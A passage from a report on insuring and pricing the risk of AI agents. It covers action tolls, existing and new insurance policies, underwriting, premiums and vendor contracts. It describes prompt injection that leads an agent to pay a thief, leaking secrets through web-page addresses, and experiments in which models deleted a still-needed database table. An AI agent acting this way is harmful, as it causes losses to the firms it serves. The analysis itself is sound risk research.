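| 200 | 40% | $42 |
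| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A simple cap on each action allowed 75% of authority with a loss of $287, about twice the loss from a reserve of 700. A firm can also use the curve to choose a reserve. Raising it from 400 to 1,000 adds 37 percentage points of authority and $250 of losses. If the agent's value rises in proportion to its authority, the increase is worthwhile only if full authority is worth more than about $680. Five invented cases are too few to show that real refund desks have a similar curve.

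With a large enough reserve, an agent can still take harmful actions. Chen had three models work on a real database in which one table looked unused but was still needed. The toll for deleting it was about 6,400 units. With a reserve of 500, no model could delete the table. With 6,500, two of the models deleted it in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. The toll limits how much damage an agent can do, but a firm still needs another way to tell whether an action is a mistake.

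Both methods also handle data theft poorly. Xu and colleagues give reading an irreversibility of zero, and Chen charges no toll for it. If the software classed opening a web page as reading, an agent could leak a secret through the page's address and still appear harmless under either method. Yet 93.1% of the 10,037 public security incidents that Xu and colleagues sorted by type involved exposed private data or secrets. They also recommend that insurance policies exclude losses from prompt injection unless the customer followed agreed safeguards and the vendor's contract accepts the remaining risk. A firm that paid a low premium on those terms could still have to bear the losses from the attacks it most wanted to insure against.

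### Commercial use

Neither method appears to be in commercial use. Xu and colleagues say theirs is not an insurance product, and Chen leaves a trial on a working agent platform for later research. The most similar commercial effort is Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October 2026. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and back the remaining risk with its own money.

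Other companies price whole systems or businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC bases its prices on independent auditors' tests of how safe a system is. Testudo told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from facts such as who supplies the model and what the business uses it for.

Pricing each action would require better records than many firms have. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes two incidents in which it was hard to reconstruct what an agent had done and why. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers who proposed ARS, a protocol for locking up funds and paying claims when agents fail, see accurate pricing models as the real bottleneck.

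A firm can still use parts of these methods in its own controls. For example, the online shop could require review for actions that are hard to reverse, and limit each customer's total monthly refunds as well as the size of each refund.

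## How existing insurance policies treat losses caused by AI

To calculate its retained loss, a firm has to know whether its insurance will pay. In the earlier example, an injected instruction led an agent to pay $900,000 to a thief, and the insurer accepted the claim, subject to a $250,000 sublimit. A real insurer might reject the claim. Most current policies are written on the assumption that the attacker and the payer are both human, so a payment made by an agent does not clearly meet their terms.

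### One payment under five policies

The firm would probably turn first to its cyber policy. These policies commonly cover ransoms, lost business, system restoration, investigations and legal costs. Payment often depends on a defined event, such as a "security failure" or "unauthorized access", and the definitions differ between policies, according to Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026). The agent had valid credentials and permission to pay invoices, and the thief only sent an email to an address that accepts mail from anyone. The insurer can therefore argue that nobody gained unauthorized access. The firm can reply that the thief had no authority to give the agent orders and took control of it just as someone with a stolen password would have. Leung and colleagues give this question as an example of a gray area.

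The firm would have a stronger claim if the attack had caused an event that the policy names. If the agent had emailed customer records to the thief, the firm could have claimed for a data breach. Its claim would be weaker if the agent had misread an invoice, because there would be no attacker. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, suggests that a poor decision within an agent's authority may look more like an operational or professional loss than a cyber event. It advises keeping logs of the agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. These logs could show whether an attack occurred.

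Crime insurance covers stolen money, often with a lower limit for payments made under deception. Some wording covers only the deception of an employee, so the parties may dispute who was deceived. Pan (2026) imagines an insurer using similar wording in a cyber policy to refuse claims for an agent's mistakes because the agent had logged in properly, its actions were authorized, and nobody had deceived an employee. Claims can be disputed even when a person was deceived. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after criminals impersonated its executives on video calls and persuaded an employee to transfer the money. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes that the parties to such a claim would probably dispute whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent.

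Human approval of payments could therefore affect insurance coverage as well as security. If a clerk approves a thief's invoice, the firm can at least say that the thief deceived an employee. Even a reviewer who catches few bad payments might therefore make it easier for the firm to claim for the ones the reviewer misses.

Professional liability insurance covers clients' claims that a firm did its work negligently. Technology companies buy a version called technology errors and omissions, or tech E&O. Neither would normally cover the firm's own stolen money, because no client has lost anything. But if an accounting firm's agent had paid the $900,000 from a client's account, the client could sue and the policy might pay. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports that some insurers now decline to cover liability for AI-generated outputs under tech E&O policies.

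General liability insurance covers bodily injury, damage to tangible property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A stolen payment fits none of these categories. A deleted database doesn't either, because standard US policies have specified since 2001 that electronic data is not tangible property (PLUS, 2021). Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, so it would not replace the stolen money, but it might pay if shareholders sued the directors for overstating the agent's safeguards.

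The same incident can therefore lead to claims under several policies, and Fenwick argues that cover depends more on how a claimant frames the case than on the technology involved. The firm that lost $900,000 would bear $50,000 of the loss if its cyber policy paid without a sublimit, $650,000 if the sublimit applied, and all $900,000 if the insurer refused to pay. If the firm assigns these outcomes probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, its expected loss is $630,000, plus the cost of disputing coverage.

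### Silent cover

Silent cover is insurance that neither explicitly covers nor excludes losses caused by AI, so it is unclear whether the policy would pay for them. The term comes from silent cyber, an earlier problem with policies that did not mention computer attacks. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2024) divides that problem into two parts: insurers covered losses they had not intended to cover, and they had not charged for that coverage.

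The 2017 NotPetya malware attack led to $3 billion in insurance claims, including $2.7 billion under property and casualty policies that did not mention cyber risks, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Regulators Call on Insurers to Strengthen the Cyber Underwriting Process*. The food company Mondelez claimed under a property policy that covered physical loss or damage to electronic data. Its insurer, Zurich, refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts, and the companies settled in 2022 after four years in court. Meanwhile, the insurance market Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses.

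Most insurers have not yet decided how their policies treat AI losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND studied insurers' filings with US state regulators and sorted the insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those that do neither. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the last group was the largest. The researchers identified that group by elimination, so its size is an inference. They concluded that a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI losses, but that disputes are more likely.

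Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies. The estimate is plausible because specialist AI insurance is still a small market, though Trout's company sells an alternative to those policies. Insurers can reduce doubt about what a conventional policy covers by changing its wording. In March 2024, Coalition added wording to its cyber policies that covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions. That wording would do more for the firm whose agent paid the thief than a policy that requires an employee to have been deceived, but it leaves many other AI mistakes uncovered.

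### The standard exclusions of January 2026

An exclusion is policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most US general liability policies are based. In January 2026, three ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect:

| Form | Policy it amends | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
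|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a US association of insurance agents, gives the full definition, which lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples. An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition.

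An insurer can add one of these exclusions to a policy, leave it out or write its own. The exclusions amend liability policies and don't affect a firm's cyber or crime insurance. A firm whose agent paid a thief or deleted a database would lose little coverage because of them, since its general liability policy would not have covered the loss anyway. They matter more if an agent gives a customer dangerous advice or publishes something defamatory. The solar installer Wolf River Electric has sued Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in Google's AI search summaries. Under either of the first two forms, an insurer could refuse to cover a similar claim.

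The most disputed words in AI exclusions are likely to be "arising out of". Rosanes gives the example, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If someone later makes a claim over that job, the exclusion could apply even though AI played only a small part. The law firm Shumaker points out in *The New AI Coverage Fight* that AI is already built into ordinary office software, so an insurer with a broad enough exclusion could often find some connection between AI and a claim.

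Courts may not accept so broad a reading. According to the law blog Policyholder Pulse, they generally interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and they have refused to let similar phrases bar every claim with a remote connection to the excluded conduct. Policyholders have won where the injury could have happened without that conduct. If an exclusion covers only some allegations in a lawsuit, the insurer must usually still pay to defend the whole case.

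Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret AI exclusions. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* describes the nearest decided dispute, which concerns social media. A US court ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against lawsuits over harm to children. The insurance covered accidents, and the court held that Meta's design choices were deliberate, whether or not the company meant to cause harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* objects that companies also design other products intentionally, and questions why software should be treated differently.

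An insurer could use the same reasoning against a firm that chose to let its agent act without review. The argument would be weaker if a prompt injection caused the loss. The court found that Meta intended its features to increase use by young people, but a firm doesn't intend what a hijacked agent does.

### Broader exclusions and lower limits

Some insurers have written much wider exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley has one for D&O, professional and fiduciary liability policies (fiduciary policies cover people who manage benefit plans). It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It also excludes claims over a firm's failure to recognize AI-generated content from others, its AI policies and training, and what it tells the public about its AI. If the accounting firm had this exclusion in its professional and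 D&O policies, it could lose cover for both the client's lawsuit and a shareholder lawsuit, neither of which the ISO forms would affect.

An insurer can also cover AI losses but cap the payout below the policy's full limit. *Silent AI Is Dead* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Beazley and QBE were introducing AI sublimits in cyber policies, at around 10% of the policy limit. On a $5 million policy, that would be $500,000. If no other sublimit applied to the $900,000 payment, the firm would bear $400,000 after the deductible. A firm that searched its policy only for the word "exclusion" could miss the sublimit.

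### Filings, approvals and actual use

In the regulated US market, an insurer generally has to file an exclusion with a state, get permission to use it and add it to the customer's policy before it can affect a claim. Much more is known about the first two steps than about the third.

*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions by November 2026, but not all had put them into use. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions filed by July 31, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 (58%) were in force. Rosanes reports that almost all concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. One insurer can account for many records by filing in many states. A record in force means that the insurer may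 use the exclusion, but it doesn't show how many policies contain it.

Regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to an April 23 report by The Information cited by the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers with approval.

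Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms, and Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know either. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted before the forms took effect that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but his company sells insurance to fill the resulting gap. Filings give an incomplete count because surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks, generally do not have to file their forms. A firm can find out whether its own policy contains the exclusions by reading its renewal documents.

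### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports, using language models to help find and check evidence. They found no clear position in 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they coded 243 (53%) as expressly covered, 127 (28%) as silent and 91 (20%) as excluded.

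These figures do not mean that insurers would pay 53% of AI claims, because the researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's website named it, even though the contract might restrict or exclude it. They say that requiring evidence from policy wording would have produced substantially fewer covered combinations. Fourteen of the 26 products were designed to cover AI and only six were ordinary types of policy, so the sample differs greatly from the insurance most firms own. It also gives a niche product as much weight as standard cyber insurance.

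The study is more useful for comparing products. The coders found that Berkley's exclusion for D&O and professional policies applied to 39 of the 55 threats, and the ISO exclusions to only three. However, they read the ISO forms narrowly and warn that the phrase "arising out of" could make those exclusions apply much more broadly. No product expressly covered or excluded the lethal trifecta.

In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 public AI incidents and found that the number of products covering a threat was barely related to how often it appeared. Seven products covered model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be missing from the public incidents because it attracts less publicity than fraud. Even so, the number of insurers advertising cover for a threat is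 a poor guide to how much a firm should worry about it.

### Whether insurers should withdraw

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about covering AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. A fault in a widely used model could cause similar losses at many insured firms at once. Insurers also have little loss history, and CSIS adds that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Lam argues that without AI exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all, leaving them without cover for ordinary accidents too.

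The growth of litigation is weaker evidence. CSIS cites a 978% increase in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. But in the database that RAND examined, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. An insurer deciding whether to cover a shop's AI customer service agent can learn little from those 150 cases.

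If insurers exclude AI losses, they will not collect the claims records they need to price the risk. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) notes that cyber insurance developed before insurers had extensive claims data, with the help of scenario analysis and reinsurance (insurance for insurers). An insurer could start with a low coverage limit and raise it as it learns more about AI losses. Silent cover is a poor way to learn about them because an insurer may pay a claim without recording that an agent caused the loss.

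CSIS also argues that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses won't undertake activities they cannot insure. The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They say that existing liability policies already cover AI, and they expect insurers to develop explicit AI cover as they did for cyber risks. But this time customers may lose cover before they can buy a replacement. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, firms could already buy separate cyber insurance, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors in the regulated market.

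Some slowing may be desirable, however. The online shop in the earlier example gave its agent too much freedom once others bore most of the losses without charging the shop for it. Silent cover can have this effect, because the insurer has not raised the premium to reflect the agent's permissions. If an exclusion made the shop bear those losses, it would have a reason to review large refunds again.

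## Insurance written for AI agents

As ordinary policies exclude more AI losses, some insurers have begun to sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes certain losses caused by AI. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow, with limits of up to $50 million. The largest companies would need limits ten to a hundred times as high.

### The products on sale

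The German reinsurer Munich Re sells a performance guarantee. If a vendor promises that its model will misread no more than 2% of invoices and it misreads 4%, the insurer bears the cost, and nobody has to establish why the model went wrong. The guarantee suits a model that does the same task thousands of times, but it is little help to a firm whose agent works well all year and then deletes a database. Trout and colleagues expect such guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI insurance. HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched a liability policy for small businesses in March 2026, according to the marketing site insureyouragent-com.pages.dev.

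Other insurers add AI cover to existing policies. CFC added it to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, according to McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026). Cowbell's Prime One, a cyber policy for US organizations with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion, expressly covers AI incidents, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adopting wording that expressly covers AI, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions.

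Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, sells a separate AI policy. It covers claims that an agent made a wrong decision or acted when it should have passed the decision to a person. Armilla describes most of this cover in terms of harm to others, so the policy might pay if an accounting firm's agent sent a client's money to a thief, but might not if the agent sent the firm's own money.

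| Policy | What it covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Mainly others' claims over AI errors, outputs and agents' actions | $25 million |
| AIUC | Liability when a vendor's agent fails | $50 million |
| Cowbell Prime One | AI incidents, within a cyber policy | $10 million |
| Cowbell AI Liability | The firm's own losses and others' claims | Not announced |

### Cowbell's trigger and the firm that allows everything

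Cowbell's separate AI policy for small and medium-sized US businesses will be available from January 1, 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). An incident occurs if an AI tool does something it was not authorized to do, skips a required approval, reveals confidential data, gives inaccurate or unsafe output, or escapes the firm's controls. Manipulation by an attacker, unstable behavior, model drift and algorithmic discrimination also count.

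This trigger would help the firm whose agent paid $900,000 to a thief. The policy covers direct transaction losses, including money lost through manipulation, so the firm would not have to show that anyone broke into its systems or deceived an employee. It could claim even if it had let the agent pay every invoice without review.

An agent's honest mistakes are harder to claim for, because the transaction cover applies to money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. Suppose the online shop's agent misreads a complaint and wrongly refunds $3,000. If the shop required approval for large refunds and the agent acted without it, the loss seems to qualify. If the shop had authorized every refund, the agent skipped no approval and exceeded no limit. The mistake might still trigger the policy as inaccurate output, but that isn't one of the three causes listed for transaction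 losses. The shop might therefore recover the cost of investigating the mistake but not the $3,000. In that case, giving the agent full freedom would narrow the shop's cover as well as increase its losses.

The policy wording may be more generous than these summaries suggest. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports three examples from Cowbell. In one, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders without human sign-off, so the firm evidently had an approval process. In another, a quoting agent runs up charges in a loop because the firm's spending controls were weak, which suggests that poor controls do not rule out every claim. Before buying, a firm that lets its agent pay freely should ask whether a mistaken payment within the agent's authority counts as a control failure.

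The trigger could also reward shops for rules that exist only on paper. An agent can rarely exceed a permission that software enforces, but it can easily break a rule that appears only in a staff handbook, and each breach might count as an incident. Unless the insurer checks, a shop could therefore widen its cover by writing strict rules and enforcing none of them. But if an employee carelessly approves a mistaken refund, the agent had the approval it needed, and the shop may have a weaker claim than if nobody had reviewed the refund.

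Cover from a startup called Klaimee begins at a different point, when an agent acts on its own, according to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*. That would suit a firm that authorized everything much better, but the insurer would take on more risk and would need to charge for it.

### AIUC's certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance to a certificate for AI agents, AIUC-1. The certificate has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by the security executive Zeltser. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's evidence each year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests each quarter. The insurance is for AI vendors and their customers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It has a limit of $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial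 Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first company with a policy based on the certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but ElevenLabs does not say how many they failed. If the tests were evenly divided, each category had about 417. Even if the agents passed every test in a category, their true failure rate there could be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence.

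ElevenLabs says the agents its customers build on its platform start as much as 75% of the way to certification. The vendor's certificate therefore may not cover a voice agent that a shop has connected to its refund system. Zeltser warns that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. He advises buyers to check what the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

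Zeltser also points to a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while vendors choose their own auditors. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would suffer from losses on agents they had certified. This is partly convincing, since rating agencies had no such stake. But other insurers back AIUC's policies, so AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how much of each claim it pays itself.

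### How underwriters judge an agent

An underwriter first needs to know what the agent does. Trout and colleagues list questions such as whether it recommends actions or carries them out, whether it deals with customers, how open-ended its work is, and whether it works with other agents. They compare a certified agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarizes documents for a law firm. The two might share a model and safeguards, but a mistake by the trading agent could cost far more.

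The underwriter assesses access by checking the agent's permissions and whether the firm can undo the agent's changes. The underwriter assesses oversight by asking how cases reach a person and how often people override the agent. A low override rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Reviewers can miss most of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, so a firm can truthfully report that a person approves every payment and still catch few bad ones. An insurer would learn more from how many planted errors the reviewers catch. Trout and colleagues also suggest asking who manages the firm's AI risk and whether that person can explain basic safeguards, such as the rule of two.

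Insurers vary widely in how they test agents. Klaimee scans public information, asks 30 questions about governance and sends the agent more than 100 test probes, all in under 24 hours. If an agent withstood 100 probes, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. Klaimee lists five kinds of failure, including prompt injection and data leakage. If the agent withstood 20 probes for each kind, its failure rate for any one of them could still be up to 14%. Mount, another startup, also attacks a customer's system, and fixes weaknesses before insuring the remaining risk. Testudo, by contrast, can quote within an hour from facts such as who supplies the model.

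Applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly, whether by accident or on purpose, and an annual form misses changes made during the year, such as a firm switching off its reviews. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage data from model providers, much as car insurers collect driving data. The data could show which tools an agent calls, how often it moves money, and whether the firm's human checkpoints are operating. Harbor combines insurance with real-time measurement of an agent's risk, according to Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents*. An insurer with this kind of data depends less on a firm's answers, but the firm has to let another company monitor its agents.

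### From the answers to a premium

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for the premium. Trout and three of the co-authors work for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance.

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

**Severity** is the average cost of a loss to the insurer. To estimate it, insurers can draw on incident records and the costs of similar losses that did not involve AI. Red teaming shows how bad the worst cases could be.

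**Probability** is the chance of a loss each time the firm uses the agent. Until there are enough claims to estimate it, Trout and colleagues would rely on performance tests.

**Exposure** is how much the firm uses the agent. Insurers usually estimate this from revenue, but a large firm may use its agent very little. Counting the agent's calls to its model would be more accurate and would stop light users from subsidizing heavy ones.

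Suppose the shop lets its agent pay small refunds without review. One request in 250 leads to a loss, the average loss is $150, and the insurer pays 80% of it, or $120. Expected claims are

$120 × 0.4% × 200,000 = $96,000 a year

The **system** factor adjusts the premium for the agent's design and safeguards. Trout and colleagues would give a larger discount for CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the planner, than for a filter that a clever attacker can evade. They note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Tests of the finished system already reflect its safeguards, so this factor should cover only what the tests miss, to avoid counting a safeguard twice.

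Insurance costs more in sectors where errors have more serious consequences, so an agent in financial services would cost more to insure than the same agent managing a retailer's stock.

**Accumulation** is a charge for causes of loss that could affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues consider this risk low or manageable for now, partly because insurers can exclude it. They recommend excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, including outages and hallucinations, but hallucinations are among the main things a deploying firm wants to insure against. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without good logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the firm's own configuration caused a loss.

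Dividing by one minus the **profit margin** makes profit a fixed share of the premium. If the system and sector factors are 1, accumulation is 1.04 and the margin is 20%, the shop's premium is

$96,000 × 1.04 / 0.8 = $124,800

or 1.3 times the expected claims.

The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, so the margin has to cover them. It also has no charge for bad years. The firm from the earlier example, with an expected loss of $240,000 and a CVaR95 of $4.8 million, would pay $312,000 to insure all its losses at the same 1.3 multiple. Xu and colleagues' formula, which charges for bad years, gave $1,692,000.

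A discount may also be too small to pay for the safeguard that earns it. For the shop, 25% off the premium is $31,200. If an employee costs $5 per request, that would pay for employees to handle 6,240 more requests, or about 3% of the total. AgentSys lowered completion by almost 10 percentage points with GPT-5.1, so the discount alone would not justify installing it.

### Why the premium has to follow permissions

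Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else pays for the losses. Suppose the insurer pays 80% of every loss. The next table compares a flat premium of $124,800 with a premium of 1.3 times the expected claims at each level of freedom.

| What the agent does without review | Expected claims | Net value, flat premium | Net value, premium of 1.3 times claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $16,000 | $371,200 | $475,200 |
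| Small refunds | $96,000 | $671,200 | $671,200 |
| Everything | $320,000 | $695,200 | $404,000 |

With the flat premium, the shop gains $24,000 by giving its agent full freedom, while the insurer collects $124,800 and expects to pay $320,000 in claims. If the insurer raised the flat premium to $416,000 to cover those claims, the shop would do better to cancel the policy and let its agent pay only small refunds, which would net $700,000. When the premium depends on the agent's permissions, the middle level is again the best insured choice, netting the shop about $671,000.

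That is still $28,800 less than the shop would net without insurance. But insurance that pays 80% of every loss cuts the shop's CVaR95 from $1.5 million to $300,000. If the shop counts 10% of CVaR95 as a cost, the policy lowers that cost by $120,000, which is more than the $28,800 it gives up, so it should buy the policy.

The insurer can prevent the moral hazard without an exact estimate of the risk by charging over $24,000 more for full freedom than for small refunds. It could also keep the flat premium but pay only 70% of each loss. Before the premium, the shop would then net $784,000 with small refunds and $780,000 with full freedom.

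Adverse selection is a different problem, in which the riskiest customers are the most likely to buy, as in Xu and colleagues' simulated market. Suppose half the shops limit their agents to small refunds and half allow everything, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If it sets premiums at 1.3 times average claims, it charges every shop $270,400. A careful shop would pay $174,400 more than its expected claims to save $120,000 on bad years, so it would go without insurance. Only the shops that cost the insurer $320,000 each would remain. Detailed underwriting helps with both problems, but an insurer has to keep checking after the sale to prevent moral hazard.

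AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". For the shop, that is true only if the premium or the terms depend on what the agent is allowed to do.

Cyber insurance provides some evidence that insurers can make customers safer. Trout and colleagues find that over eight years, the quarter of large US cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) averaged 29% below the market. They attribute this partly to careful selection of customers and help with security, but a group chosen for its low loss ratios would look good even if insurers differed only by luck. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insured firms may have been more careful to begin with, though, and Trout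 and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers improve security.

### Prices, claims and take-up

There is little public evidence on prices. The marketing site agentinsured-eu.pages.dev lists annual premiums of $15,000 to $45,000 for a $5 million limit in 2026, depending on autonomy, sector and the quality of governance. It describes the range as an observation of an emerging market, not an offer.

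If insurers charge 1.3 times expected claims, these premiums imply claims of about $11,500 to $34,600 a year per customer, far below the shop's $96,000. Deductibles could explain much of the gap. Most of the shop's losses are single refunds of about $150, which the shop would probably have to pay itself under a real policy.

The range also suggests that premiums vary less than the risk does. The highest premium is three times the lowest, but the shop's expected loss is twenty times higher with full freedom than with full review. If autonomy explained the whole range, the $30,000 difference would be just enough to discourage the shop from choosing full freedom. Sector and governance must explain part of it, so the difference due to autonomy is probably too small to do that. A 25% discount on a $45,000 premium is $11,250, and a 40% discount is $18,000.

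Insurers' statements do not show whether an agent's permissions change what customers pay. Cowbell uses three AI-specific factors: autonomy, observability and governance. Bacudo's account does not give the effect of each on the premium. Cowbell will sell the policy through the surplus lines market, so its rates may never appear in state filings.

Cowbell's policy has not started, so its three example claims are illustrations, not losses it has paid. ElevenLabs' announcement describes what insurance makes possible but reports no claims. In a Geneva Association report cited by Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of business leaders expressed a need for insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These figures document demand, but they don't show how many have bought such insurance.

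Trout and colleagues recommend that regulators require insurers to report the number of affirmative AI policies in force, the premiums collected and the loss ratios, as US regulators already do for cyber insurance. Those figures would show whether firms are buying the cover and whether it pays out. Regulators would also need premium data broken down by level of autonomy to find out whether an agent's permissions affect prices.

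## How vendor contracts divide the losses

When an agent causes a loss that no insurer will pay, the firm may try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, but standard contracts leave nearly all of the loss with the firm. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for an agent that causes a $2 million loss. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, the firm recovers at most 5% of its loss. It recovers nothing if the whole loss counts as consequential loss, which these contracts usually exclude.

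To recover a loss from the vendor, a firm must first show that the vendor was responsible and broke a promise. The contract's exclusions then rule out some kinds of loss, and its cap limits the payment for the rest. Lawsuits by outsiders may instead fall under an indemnity, which is a promise to pay another party's losses from certain claims.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

Vendor contracts usually leave the losses with the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf. The customer decides how much access and authority an agent gets, and must supervise it as closely as the possible consequences require. Customers are also responsible for the agent's payments and must take any errors to their bank or payment provider. The firm whose agent paid $900,000 to a thief would therefore have to go to its bank first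 to try to recover the money.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. Google Cloud (2026) added terms for agentic AI services in April 2025. In October 2026 it extended its usage restrictions to agents, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks contract changes. A customer that breaks those restrictions, for example by using an agent for a prohibited high-risk activity, may also have to pay Google's costs if a third party sues.

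Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), which covers its ready-made Agentforce agents for sales and customer service, is more helpful to customers on one point. Salesforce promises that its AI features will process a customer's data only according to the customer's documented instructions. If an agent obeyed a prompt injection, the customer could argue that Salesforce broke this promise, because the instruction came from an attacker. Salesforce could reply that the customer had told the agent to read messages from strangers.

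### What the vendor promises

In the May 2025 version of its main business contract, OpenAI warrants, or promises, that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Otherwise it supplies them "as is", and the customer must judge whether the output is accurate enough to use. Anthropic gives no warranty about performance.

A vendor's promise that its agent will perform as documented does little for a firm that suffers a prompt injection. If the documentation warns that the agent is vulnerable to such attacks, the vendor can argue that a hijacked agent performed as described.

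Salesforce gives a similar warranty but limits what the customer can claim for a breach. If Salesforce does not fix the problem within 30 days, the customer can end the contract and get back prepaid fees for the rest of the term. With six months left on a prepaid one-year, $100,000 contract, the refund would be $50,000, which would cover 2.5% of a $2 million loss.

### Excluded losses and the cap

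A direct loss comes from the product's failure itself, such as the cost of repairing it. A consequential loss comes from what the customer was using the product for, such as the sales a shop loses while its website is down. Lawyers often dispute which kind a loss is, so vendors also exclude some kinds of loss by name.

Suppose an agent deletes a firm's order database. The firm loses $1.4 million in profit, pays $350,000 to rebuild the data and spends $250,000 on a substitute service. The table shows how the exclusions would probably apply if the firm had paid $100,000 in fees and proved a breach for which it could claim damages.

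| Loss | OpenAI | Anthropic | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profit, $1.4 million | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Rebuilding data, $350,000 | Open to argument | Excluded | Open to argument |
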